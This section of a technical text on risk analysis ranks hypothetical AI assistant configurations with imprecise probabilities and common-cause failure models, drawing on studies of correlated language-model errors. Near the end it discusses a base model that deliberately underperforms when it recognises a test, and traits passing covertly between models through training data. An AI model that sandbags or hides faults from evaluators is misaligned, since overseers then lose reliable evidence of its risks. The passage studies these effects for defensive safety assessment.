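Paté-Cornell (1996), in *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, distinguished six levels of sophistication in how analysts deal with uncertainty. Abrahamsson (2002), in *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*, describes each of them. Applied to A and B, with the figures from the earlier examples, they look like this:

| Level | What the analyst produces | Result for A and B |
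|---|---|---|
| 0 | A list of hazards | Both can explain a dangerous step, but only A can act |
| 1 | The worst possible loss | A catastrophe in either case |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | 1 in 160 a year for A, 1 in 790 for B |
| 3 | A best estimate | 1 in 5,000 for A, 1 in 25,000 for B |
| 4 | One distribution that mixes chance with lack of knowledge | One risk curve for each |
| 5 | A family of distributions that keeps the two apart | Many risk curves for each, one per set of assumptions |

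The higher levels are not always better. A list of hazards is enough when a remedy is cheap and the decision is clear, and Paté-Cornell accepted that people often manage risks well without explicitly analyzing uncertainty.

Level 2 is the most common approach in many branches of engineering, according to Abrahamsson, but it is a poor basis for ranking because the order of the upper bounds need not match the order of the averages. Suppose A's risk averages 0.0004 with an upper bound of 0.002, while D's averages 0.0003 with an upper bound of 0.005 because the company knows less about D. Ranking by upper bounds ranks D as riskier than A, although D's average risk is lower.

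The middle position starts from the family of curves at level 5. An analyst who uses a single distribution, as in the Monte Carlo simulation described earlier, weights each set of assumptions and averages over them. An analyst who takes the middle position leaves out the weights if nobody has a good basis for them, and checks whether B is safer than A on every curve. Paté-Cornell's 2025 essay instead recommends Bayesian probabilities because they combine both kinds of uncertainty in one measure.

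### Intervals and sets of distributions

The simplest way to leave out the weights is to give a range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an evaluator who is unsure of a 40% chance of inaccurate output could put the chance between 25% and 50%. This range means the evaluator thinks an error is at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin flips, and at most as likely as getting heads in one flip.

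An interval like this is shorthand for a set of probability distributions, which specialists call a credal set. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, builds on the theory in Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. The set $\mathcal{M}$ contains every distribution $\mu$ that fits the evidence, along with any average of two members. An event $E$ then has a lower and an upper probability:

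$$\underline{P}(E) = \min_{\mu \in \mathcal{M}} \mu(E) \qquad\qquad \overline{P}(E) = \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{M}} \mu(E)$$

If the set of probability distributions has only one member, the lower and upper bounds are equal and this is ordinary probability theory. A set containing every possible distribution represents the analyst's complete ignorance.

A credal network applies the idea to a Bayesian network. *Logical Credal Networks* (2021) describes a version in which each row of a node's table holds an interval instead of a number. *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (2013) notes that when every interval shrinks to a point, the result is an ordinary Bayesian network.

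The company may know only that the probability of a blind spot in the base model is between 0.1 and 0.3. In the network for C's two filters, the first filter then fails with a probability between 0.125 and 0.275, and both filters fail with a probability between 0.066 and 0.194. These ranges overlap, but for any blind-spot probability between 0.1 and 0.3, the second filter fails on between 53% and 70% of the projects that get past the first. C's misuse risk is therefore always lower than A's and always higher than B's, which is 30% of A's.

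A credal network covers only uncertainty about the probabilities in a model. *Strategy Selection in Influence Diagrams using Imprecise Probabilities* (2012) describes it as a set of Bayesian networks with the same graph but different parameters. If malicious users learn which answers the filters miss and change their wording, the graph needs another arrow, and no choice of blind-spot probability can replace it. An analyst who is unsure whether an arrow belongs in the graph has to build a second network and check whether the order holds in both.

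Specialists also disagree about whether the set should include mixtures of its networks. Most authors include them, while *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017) favours leaving them out because the set is then easier to interpret as a sensitivity analysis. The dispute does not affect a ranking by average risk, since a mixture's average lies between the lowest and highest averages of the networks in it.

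Robust decision-making, developed at the RAND Corporation, applies a similar idea to whole simulation models. Analysts run the model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions without first assigning probabilities to them. They look for options that do acceptably well under most combinations, and for the conditions under which each option does badly.

For B, the condition is easy to find. Let $m$ be A's misuse risk, and let $u_A$ and $u_B$ be the risks from unauthorised action. B's misuse risk is $0.3m$, so B is more dangerous than A only if

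$$u_B > u_A + 0.7m$$

With the fault tree's figures, the right-hand side is 0.00017. The estimate for $u_B$ was 0.00001, so the order would change only if that estimate were 17 times too low. The company can then look into whether code that users run by hand could be that dangerous.

### Three tests of whether one configuration is safer

Write $R_A(\mu)$ for A's yearly risk under the model $\mu$, and let $\mathcal{M}$ now be the set of all admissible models, meaning those that the analyst is not prepared to rule out. By interval dominance, B is safer than A if B's highest possible risk is below A's lowest:

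$$\max_{\mu \in \mathcal{M}} R_B(\mu) < \min_{\mu \in \mathcal{M}} R_A(\mu)$$

This test compares B under the worst assumptions for B with A under the best assumptions for A, even if the two sets of assumptions contradict each other. The test behind maximality uses the same model for both:

$$\max_{\mu \in \mathcal{M}} \left[ R_B(\mu) - R_A(\mu) \right] < 0$$

A configuration is maximal if no other configuration beats it under every plausible assumption. This test ranks every pair that interval dominance ranks, and it can also rank pairs that interval dominance leaves unranked.

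Troffaes shows the difference with bets on a coin that lands heads with a probability between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, so its expected value is between 1.12 and 2.80. Another pays 4.1 on heads but loses 0.3 on tails, so its expected value is between 0.93 and 2.78. The intervals overlap almost entirely, so interval dominance ranks neither bet above the other. But the first bet is worth more at every probability in that range, by between 0.02 and 0.19.

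In the six-bet example, interval dominance eliminates one bet and maximality eliminates two. One of the four bets that maximality keeps pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands, but it is not the best bet at any probability. A stricter rule, E-admissibility, eliminates this bet because it keeps only options that are best under at least one admissible model. Maximality and E-admissibility agree when there are only two options, so the choice between them matters when a company is drawing up a shortlist from a larger set.

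Both tests above compare one figure per configuration, the probability of the top event. Stochastic dominance compares whole risk curves. If $X_A$ and $X_B$ are the yearly deaths caused by A and B, B dominates A when

$$P_\mu(X_B > x) \le P_\mu(X_A > x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

with a strictly lower probability for at least one $x$. To rank B as safer, the analyst would require this under every model in $\mathcal{M}$. A's and D's risk curves crossed in an earlier example, so neither dominates the other.

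*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) points out that a rule can guard against ignorance about the right model and still accept a known, severe risk because the average outcome is favourable. The stricter test is meant to prevent this, so a company most concerned about the largest disasters should compare the curves as well as the averages.

Troffaes assumes that the decision does not influence the uncertain variables, which can easily be false for an AI product. If A's tools attract malicious users whom B would not, the number of attempts is no longer a shared input, and the analyst must use a separate number for each configuration.

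### Overlapping intervals with a certain order

Suppose A's yearly risk is somewhere between 0.00002 and 0.002, and B's is always one fifth of it:

| | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's risk | 0.00002 | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| B's risk | 0.000004 | 0.00004 | 0.0004 |
| Difference | 0.000016 | 0.00016 | 0.0016 |

B's interval reaches up to 0.0004, well above the bottom of A's, so interval dominance leaves the pair unranked. But the high value for B can occur only if A's risk is 0.002. Under each model the difference is

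$$R_A - R_B = 0.8\,R_A \ge 0.000016$$

so B is safer whatever the true value of A's risk. The company needs no probabilities for the values between 0.00002 and 0.002.

B would still rank as safer than A if its risk could be anywhere from 5% to 90% of A's, rather than exactly one fifth. But if the plausible range extended to 110%, the pair would be unranked, even if B were safer at nearly every ratio in that range. The strength of the ranking therefore depends entirely on the evidence that B's risk is lower than A's.

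### Two filters with unknown dependence

Now suppose that each of C's filters fails on 20% of malicious projects, but the company does not know how often they fail on the same ones. Out of 100 projects, each filter lets 20 through. If they are the same 20, both filters fail 20% of the time. If no project is on both lists, the filters never fail together. The general limits, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, are

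$$\max(0,\; p_1 + p_2 - 1) \;\le\; P(\text{both fail}) \;\le\; \min(p_1, p_2)$$

For $p_1 = p_2 = 0.2$, they give a range from 0 to 0.2. Assuming independence gives 0.04, near the lower end, and the blind-spot network gave 0.13.

With the fault tree's other figures, C's total risk lies between 0.0001 and 0.0002. A's is 0.0002, so the company can say that C is no more dangerous than A, but not that it is safer. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), which applies credal sets to AI regulation, calls a gamble "marginally desirable" if its expected gain is not negative even in the worst case. Switching from A to C is marginally desirable if the filter has no drawbacks, but if it slows the assistant down, the worst case is a loss.

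Adding more filters of the same quality does not lower the upper limit on the probability that they all fail. Three independent filters would all fail with probability 0.008, but if the dependence between them is unknown, the limit is still 0.2. A second filter that failed on only 5% of projects would lower the limit to 0.05, which would cut the misuse risk by at least three quarters however the failures were related.

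Testing the second filter on the projects the first one missed, as suggested earlier, would also narrow the range. If the second filter catches between 20% and 50% of those projects, the probability that both fail is between 0.1 and 0.16, and C's total risk is between 0.00015 and 0.00018. C then ranks as safer than A. Murray and colleagues report that simple ways of combining the arguments in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, often rely on a questionable assumption of independence. The Fréchet limits show how much a result depends on that assumption.

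### A partial ranking of the four configurations

Here is an invented set of admissible ranges for all four configurations:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| A's risk from misuse | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| B's risk from misuse, as a share of A's | 20% | 50% |
| Share of A's misuse risk that remains with C's second filter | 60% | 100% |
| A's and C's risk from unauthorised action | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
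| B's risk from unauthorised action, as a share of A's | 10% | 80% |
| D's total risk | 0.00001 | 0.001 |

B is safer than A under every combination, because both parts of its risk are smaller. B is also safer than C, because B retains at most 50% of A's misuse risk and C retains at least 60%. C is no more dangerous than A. Pairs that include D stay unranked, because D's range overlaps all the others and shares no inputs with them. The result is a partial ranking, which leaves pairs unranked when the evidence does not settle their order.

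Checking this takes little work. The total risks of A, B and C are sums of products, and no product contains the same input twice, so the difference between any two totals reaches its largest and smallest values when every input is at one end of its range. The five inputs have 32 such combinations, and if B is safer than A in all of them, it is safer throughout the ranges.

The gap in the ranking at D reflects how different D is. Abrahamsson makes a similar point about transport. Two possible routes for a new road are easy to compare because the analyst uses the same method for both, but comparing road with rail needs more care because the methods may differ.

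### When the ranges are too wide to rank anything

Abrahamsson warns that ranges can grow so fast in a calculation that the result is more or less useless. If a risk is the product of four inputs, and each input's range spans a factor of 10, the range for the risk spans a factor of 10,000. The range grows further if the same input appears in several places and the calculation lets it take different values in each. Abrahamsson also finds intervals somewhat paradoxical, since an analyst who does not know the value of a quantity claims to know its exact limits.

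Supporters can reply that uncertainty about each configuration's total risk matters less than uncertainty about the risks the configurations do not share. In the table above, A's total risk spans a factor of 100, and B still ranks as safer. A much smaller change could overturn this result. If B's risk from unauthorised action could be 120% of A's, because users run code by hand, B would be more dangerous than A whenever unauthorised action mattered much more than misuse.

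A partial ranking also becomes more complete as evidence rules out models. Troffaes notes that under interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility, narrowing the set of admissible models also narrows the set of options still in contention. A pair of configurations that the company has already ranked keeps its order unless the new evidence shows that the original set of models left out the true one. Choosing by the worst case lacks this property, and it usually picks a single winner even under complete ignorance.

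This answers the objection for A and B better than for D. Replacing a general model with a narrower one may be the company's biggest safety decision, and it is the decision for which a partial ranking is most likely to give no order.

### Who chooses the admissible set

Under this approach, analysts use their judgement to set limits rather than probabilities. An analyst who puts B's share of unauthorised action at 80% at most can rank B below A, but one who allows up to 120% cannot. A company that assesses its own product could narrow the ranges until its preferred configuration came first.

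Test data can set some of the limits. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* mentions one method, which is to keep every model whose likelihood is at least a chosen fraction of the best model's. Suppose a filter misses 10 of 2,000 dangerous answers. The best-fitting miss rate is 0.5%. Keeping every rate with at least a tenth of its likelihood gives a range from about 0.23% to 0.92%, and lowering the fraction to a hundredth widens the range to about 0.16% to 1.1%. Someone still has to choose the fraction, but the same choice then applies to every filter. The method can't set limits for catastrophic unauthorised actions, because there are no data on them.

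The analyst can also publish the point at which the order changes. A reader who knows that B stays safer than A until $u_B$ exceeds 0.00017 can judge the ranking without accepting the analyst's limits. Wilson and colleagues would also label the knowledge behind each estimate as strong, moderate or weak. A range of 10% to 80% is better supported if it comes from a year of monitoring than from one afternoon's discussion.

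Carpenter and colleagues object that analysts cannot list every possible catastrophe, and this applies to a set of models as much as to a single one. "Every plausible assumption" means every assumption that the analysts thought of and did not dismiss. Paté-Cornell's 2025 essay offers a partial remedy, that anyone who ignores a rare but grave event should at least do so explicitly. If analysts listed the models they excluded, outsiders could object to particular exclusions, but the list would still omit any model the analysts had not considered.

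### Pairs that stay unranked

Even if the evidence does not show whether B or D is safer, the company must still offer one configuration or none, and a credal set does not determine that choice. Aven and Zio (2010) separate two tasks in risk assessment: representing the available knowledge faithfully and informing the decision-maker as well as possible. Critics can fairly say that partial rankings do the first task better than the second.

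An analyst using a single probability distribution could rank B and D, for example by estimating a 55% probability that B is safer. But if nobody has a good basis for the distribution's weights, different weights might have given 45%. The analyst can instead leave the pair unranked, without implying that the two risks are equal. The company then knows that it is choosing on other grounds, such as cost or caution, and that better evidence about D would be worth having.

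A company can also use both methods. Abrahamsson concludes that the probabilistic approach is the most promising because it has the strongest theory and can separate chance from lack of knowledge. He still recommends probability bounds as a simple check on a Monte Carlo simulation. If the simulation gives a 96% probability that B is safer than A, the company can recalculate without the simulation's assumptions about correlation. If B is still safer at every combination of the ranges' extreme values, the ranking does not depend on those assumptions. If not, the company knows which assumptions to test.

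## Whether shared uncertainties cancel when configurations use the same base model

The company builds A, B and C from one base model, so its uncertainty about that model affects its estimates for all three. Some of that uncertainty can cancel when the company compares them, which can make the comparison between A and B more reliable. But all three also share the base model's faults. The company made C's second filter from the same model, so the filter has those faults too and can be less useful than it looks.

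### Three ways a shared factor can act

An error that multiplies both risks by the same factor leaves their ratio unchanged. In the fault tree, A is five times as risky as B. If the base model makes every route to catastrophe ten times as likely as the company thinks, A is still five times as risky as B.

Suppose instead that the base model sometimes gives scientists bad advice about storing a pathogen, which they would follow whether or not the assistant had tools. If this adds 0.001 a year to both risks, their difference does not change, but their ratio falls almost to one.

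| Effect of the shared factor | A | B | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0002 | 0.00004 | 5 | 0.00016 |
| Multiplies both risks by 10 | 0.002 | 0.0004 | 5 | 0.0016 |
| Adds 0.001 to both risks | 0.0012 | 0.00104 | 1.15 | 0.00016 |

B is safer in every row, but the benefit of choosing it depends on how the factor affects the two risks. If it multiplies both, removing the tools prevents ten times as much harm as the company calculated. If it adds to both, removing the tools prevents the calculated amount, but that is only 13% of the total, and the bad advice is the more urgent problem.

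A shared factor can also act more strongly on one configuration than on the other, and then it can reverse the order. Take B and C with new invented figures, in which the company has improved C's filters and watches its tools closely. Let $t$ be the probability that the base model has a hidden fault, for example that it fails to recognise a whole class of dangerous procedures. The yearly risks are

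$$R_B = 0.00003 + 0.001t \qquad\qquad R_C = 0.00001 + 0.005t$$

Without the fault, C is the safer of the two. The fault adds five times as much to C's risk as to B's, because C has tools that can carry out a dangerous step, and because the fault may blind both of the filters that C relies on. The two risks are equal when

$$t = \frac{0.00003 - 0.00001}{0.005 - 0.001} = 0.005$$

or 0.5%.

| Probability of a hidden fault, $t$ | B | C | Lower average risk |
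|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00003 | 0.00001 | C |
| 0.5% | 0.000035 | 0.000035 | Equal |
| 2% | 0.00005 | 0.00011 | B |
| 10% | 0.00013 | 0.00051 | B |

B and C have the same base model and the same $t$, but the company still cannot rank them without knowing whether $t$ is above or below 0.5%. A shared uncertainty cancels only if it affects both configurations in a similar way.

This example also shows that paired simulation can mislead an analyst who only counts the draws in which each configuration has the lower risk. At $t = 2\%$, the base model has no fault in 98% of the draws, and C has the lower risk in all of those, so the analyst would report that C is 98% likely to be safer. But in the other 2% of draws, C's risk is higher by about 0.004, which is 200 times its advantage in the rest, so B's average risk is less than half of C's.

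Evidence about the fault can change the order too. Suppose $t$ is 2% and the company hires a team that would find the fault four times out of five if it existed. If the team finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives

$$t = \frac{0.02 \times 0.2}{0.02 \times 0.2 + 0.98} \approx 0.4\%$$

and C becomes the better choice, by a small margin.

### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

A hidden fault that blinds both of C's filters is an example of common-cause failure, the failure of several safeguards from one underlying fault. Engineers often calculate its effect with a beta factor, $\beta$, which is the share of a safeguard's failures that come from causes it has in common with the others. If each of two filters fails with probability $p$, then approximately

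$$P(\text{both fail}) = \beta p + \left[(1-\beta)p\right]^2$$

Suppose each filter fails with probability 0.2, and half of that comes from shared causes. The shared causes disable both filters with probability 0.1. Each filter also fails for reasons of its own with probability 0.1, and both do so together with probability 0.01. The total is about 0.11, compared with 0.04 for independent filters. In the fault tree, C's total risk would be 0.000155. (The blind-spot network described earlier, in which both filters failed with probability 0.13, corresponds to a beta of about 0.62.)

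A third filter of the same kind barely helps, because it reduces the probability that every filter fails only from 0.11 to 0.101. Adding more similar filters cannot bring that probability below 0.1, the probability of a failure from shared causes. With two filters, halving the failures peculiar to each one reduces the probability that both fail to 0.1025, while halving the shared failures reduces it to 0.06.

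Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this reasoning to methods for making AI systems safe. Many researchers now favour "defence in depth", the use of several imperfect protections together. If all the protections fail under the same conditions, the extra ones add nothing. Dung and Mai therefore check seven methods against seven ways of failing to see how much the failures overlap.

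An engineer might estimate the beta factor for pumps from failure records, but nobody has such records for AI filters. The factor may also vary. A malicious user who keeps rewording a request until an answer gets through is searching for the dangers that both filters miss, so a beta measured on randomly chosen answers will probably be too low for determined attackers.

### An experiment with 27 versions of one program

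In the 1980s some engineers proposed making critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. The calculation behind the proposal relied on the assumption that the versions would fail independently, which Knight and Leveson (1986) tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

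Twenty-seven students, nine at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in California, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a separate program that earlier researchers had tested several million times.

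Six programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But more than one program failed on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at their measured rates. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs failed together far more often than the total suggests. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from California, failed on every one of the same inputs. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one. Version 20 was correct on 99.9% of the tests, but it would have caught none of version 8's failures. Other pairs never failed together, and in about four fifths of all the failures only one version failed. A second version was therefore often useful, but nobody could have used the failure rates to tell which one would be.

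Roughly half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two orders. The students did not copy these mistakes from each other. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If the second explanation is right, a company that tests and repairs both of its filters could end up with fewer failures but a higher beta.

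Supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In the original paper, they were careful about how far the result extends, since the experiment covered one short program and most of the programmers had little professional experience. They concluded that using several versions together may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that the method never works.

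For C, the direction of the result matters more than its size. The students shared a specification and perhaps some textbooks, and that was enough to make their programs fail together ten times more often than independence would predict. C's filters also share a base model and its training data, so the company has less reason to assume independence than Knight and Leveson's opponents had. However, the factor of ten was measured on those 27 programs and doesn't estimate how often two filters would fail together.

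The company would also struggle to prove that its filters were independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. The difficulty also arises when the reliability requirement is much less strict. If two filters each miss 1 in 200 dangerous answers independently, both miss the same answer 1 time in 40,000. A test with 2,000 dangerous answers would then probably show no joint misses. But it would also show none more than a third of the time if the true rate were 20 times as high, at 1 in 2,000.

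### Whether language models make the same mistakes

Researchers have since measured how often language models err together, mostly on questions with known answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one covering 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

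In the smaller group of models, two models that both answered incorrectly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. In the larger group, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected at random. In that group, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even across different developers and architectures.

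In that study, the closest match to two products of one base model is a pair of Meta's Llama models. One of them adds image processing to a text model related to the other. They gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. This is only one pair, but it suggests that adapting a model for a new purpose can leave most of its mistakes in place.

These percentages are not beta factors. They describe which mistake two models make once both have made one, but a filter has only one way to miss a dangerous answer, which is to let it through. The company needs a different quantity, the chance that the second filter misses an answer that the first has already missed. If both filters fail with probability $p$ and their failures have correlation $\rho$, then

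$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.2$, a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.12, three times the figure for independent filters.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that is closer to this. It starts from the fact that two good models agree often merely because both are usually right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. The measure therefore counts only the agreement beyond chance:

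$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the agreement expected from independent models. A value of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means that they agree completely. For two filters with equal failure rates that simply pass or fail, $\kappa$ is the same as $\rho$ above. Goel and colleagues' own version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of how confident each model was.

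Researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, better filters will fail less often but will have a larger proportion of their remaining failures in common.

A second experiment by Goel and colleagues is more relevant to filters because models judged each other's work. Nine models marked the free-text answers of 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For instance, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

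An output filter made from the base model judges answers from a nearly identical model, so one would expect it to be lenient towards that model's mistakes. This leniency may not extend to dangerous answers, because judging whether an answer is dangerous differs from judging whether it is correct. A model can know that a procedure is dangerous without being able to carry it out. Goel and colleagues also note that they found a correlation and did not establish its cause.

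### How much of the overlap comes from the base model

The company can avoid many shared mistakes by building C's second filter from a different base model, but only if those mistakes come mainly from the base model rather than from questions that are hard for every model.

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) gives some evidence from experiments in which three copies of one language model each judged a teammate. For the Claude models tested, all three copies were wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. However, a statistical model predicted 3.8 to 11.2 times the independent rate using only the language model's accuracy and how difficult each teammate was to judge, so most of the overlap came from difficulty.

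*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Fifteen small models estimated quantities that few people know exactly, and they erred on the same items in the same direction. Errors were not detectably more similar within model families than between them. Kim and colleagues did find an effect of common architecture, but it was 8 percentage points, which is modest beside the 42% average.

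These results suggest that a second filter from another developer would share fewer blind spots with the first, but perhaps not many fewer. If changing developers reduced beta from 0.5 to 0.4, with the other figures unchanged, the chance that both filters fail would drop from 0.11 to about 0.094. If it reduced beta to 0.1, the chance would drop to about 0.052. The evidence on question answering makes the smaller improvement more plausible, but it is not conclusive, since none of these experiments tested filters against people trying to get past them.

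Adding more models soon stops helping in either case. If $n$ models have errors with an average correlation $\rho$, together they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. This number can never exceed $1/\rho$, a ceiling that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives for panels of AI judges. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used five models to classify software and found a correlation of about 0.52 between their answers, so the five were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations. In the study of small models, a team of 30 had a correlation of 0.59 and was worth about 1.7.

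A panel can even do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is weak evidence against C, because either of C's filters can block an answer without a vote, so C benefits whenever one of them is right to block it. This also causes more false alarms, which the experiments above did not measure for safeguards.

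### Traits that pass from one model to another

A common base model may also help faults spread during training. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025, one model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They kept only the numbers from its output and trained a "student" copy of the same model on them. The student then often named that animal as its favourite.

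*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the two models' starting weights. If teacher and student start from the same weights, training the student on the teacher's output makes it more like the teacher overall, including in ways unrelated to the data. Cloud and colleagues mostly failed when they tried to pass traits between unrelated models.

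Tang and colleagues tested the explanation on small models whose training they could compare exactly. The models in this table have the same architecture and training text but differ in their random starting weights, the order of the training text, or both. For each pair, Tang and colleagues measured how much more likely the student was to name the animal than control students trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers.

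| What teacher and student had in common | Runs in which the student exceeded every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect therefore does not require a common base, but a common base makes it much stronger. Results for unrelated models are mixed. Tang and colleagues found weak transfer between the Pythia and OLMo model families, while *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found none between OLMo and Qwen models for any of three animals. Transfer may also depend on the material used. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites work in which ordinary text carried traits between different architectures, where number sequences had mostly failed.

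The effect may also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it depends on LoRA, a common technique that trains a small addition to a model instead of the whole model. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and mostly disappeared when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed from those used in training. For example, one student model that had picked up a preference for wolves from its teacher mentioned them in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50% under the original instructions but only 13% with no instructions. Tang and colleagues dispute part of this, because they observed transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model.

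In the blind-spot example, C is at risk because the company trained its filters on examples that the base model had labelled. If the base model has a hidden tendency, such as leniency towards one kind of request, the filters could acquire it even if a person had checked every label and found nothing wrong. A filter made from another base model would be less likely to acquire the tendency, and one trained on people's labels would not acquire it this way.

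But that extrapolates from experiments on favourite animals. The experiments did not train safety filters, and researchers had deliberately given the teacher models strong preferences. For now, subliminal learning is a reason to treat the independence of C's filters as unproven, but it gives no basis for a particular value of beta.

### When tests understate what the base model can do

The estimates for A, B and C will all be too low if tests understate what the base model can do, either because the tests are weak or because the model deliberately underperforms. Murray and colleagues call this possibility "a massive common cause of underestimation" across risk models and expect it to affect their results more than any other input.

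A calculation shows how this parameter could matter so much. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests missed an ability that makes the base model 20 times as dangerous. The average risk is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 times the original estimate, and about two thirds of it comes from the case in which the tests were wrong. Improving the estimate of a filter's failure rate would matter little by comparison. However, Murray and colleagues have not confirmed their expectation. They left the parameter out of their models and report no calculation of its effect.

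They are also concerned with the size of the risk. The effect on a ranking depends on which ability the tests missed, as the fault tree for A and B shows:

| Ability that the tests missed | A | B | A's risk divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0002 | 0.00004 | 5 |
| Explaining dangerous procedures | 0.00045 | 0.00031 | 1.5 |
| Using tools to help a malicious user | 0.00062 | 0.00004 | 15 |
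| Writing code that acts on its own | 0.0004 | 0.00053 | 0.75 |

The second row raises the chance that an explanation alone is decisive from 0.03 to 0.3. Both configurations can provide an explanation, so both risks rise by similar amounts and the ratio moves towards one. The third row raises the chance that the tools are decisive from 0.072 to 0.5, which affects only A. In the last row, the risk of a catastrophic unauthorised action rises to 0.0003 for A and to 0.0005 for B, whose users run code where the company cannot monitor it. A single mistake about the shared base model can therefore leave the order unchanged, strengthen it or reverse it.

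Uneven testing can also turn a shared error into a separate one. If the company's testers spend three months on A, because it has tools and looks more dangerous, and one week on B, they will probably miss more of B's abilities than of A's. B will then look safer than it is. The company should put similar effort into both, and should assume that a skill found in one configuration is present in the others unless their design prevents its use. For example, if A can write a certain kind of harmful code, the company should assume B can too.

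Deliberate underperformance is harder to deal with, because it can defeat the test for hidden faults described earlier. In that example, the team would find the fault 80% of the time if it existed, so a clean result lowered $t$ from 2% to 0.4% and made C the better choice. Suppose instead that a base model with the fault behaves well whenever it recognises a test, so the team would find the fault only 10% of the time. A clean result would then lower $t$ only to 1.8%. If the company still assumes 80%, it will choose C after a clean result even though C's average risk is about twice B's.

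### A configuration with a different base model

The company trained D, the narrower model, separately, so D does not inherit the faults of the others' base model. A fault in that base model that keeps both of C's filters from detecting a problem does not affect D. But D can have hidden faults of its own, and what the company learns about the others' base model applies less to D.

In the crossing example, D now has a yearly risk of $0.00002 + 0.003u$, where $u$ is the probability that D's own base model has a hidden fault. The company knows only that $t$ and $u$ are each between 1% and 5%.

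| | Risk if the fault probability is 1% | Risk if it is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.00004 | 0.00008 |
| C | 0.00006 | 0.00026 |
| D | 0.00005 | 0.00017 |

The ranges for B and C overlap, but B is always safer than C because both risks depend on the same $t$, which is always above 0.5%. B and D don't share a variable in this way. B's risk is less than a quarter of D's if $t$ is 1% and $u$ is 5%, but D is safer if $t$ is 5% and $u$ is 1%. In the earlier formula for the probability that B is safer, the correlation between the two risks is lower for B and D than for B and C.

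If $t$ and $u$ were always equal, B would be safer than D across the whole range. The two values might be fairly close, since different developers train their models on similar text by similar methods. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions on 568 questions by three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 for each pair. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. But those were general-purpose models answering the same questions, whereas D is narrow, and similar mistakes in forecasting do not show that two models are equally likely to have a dangerous hidden fault.

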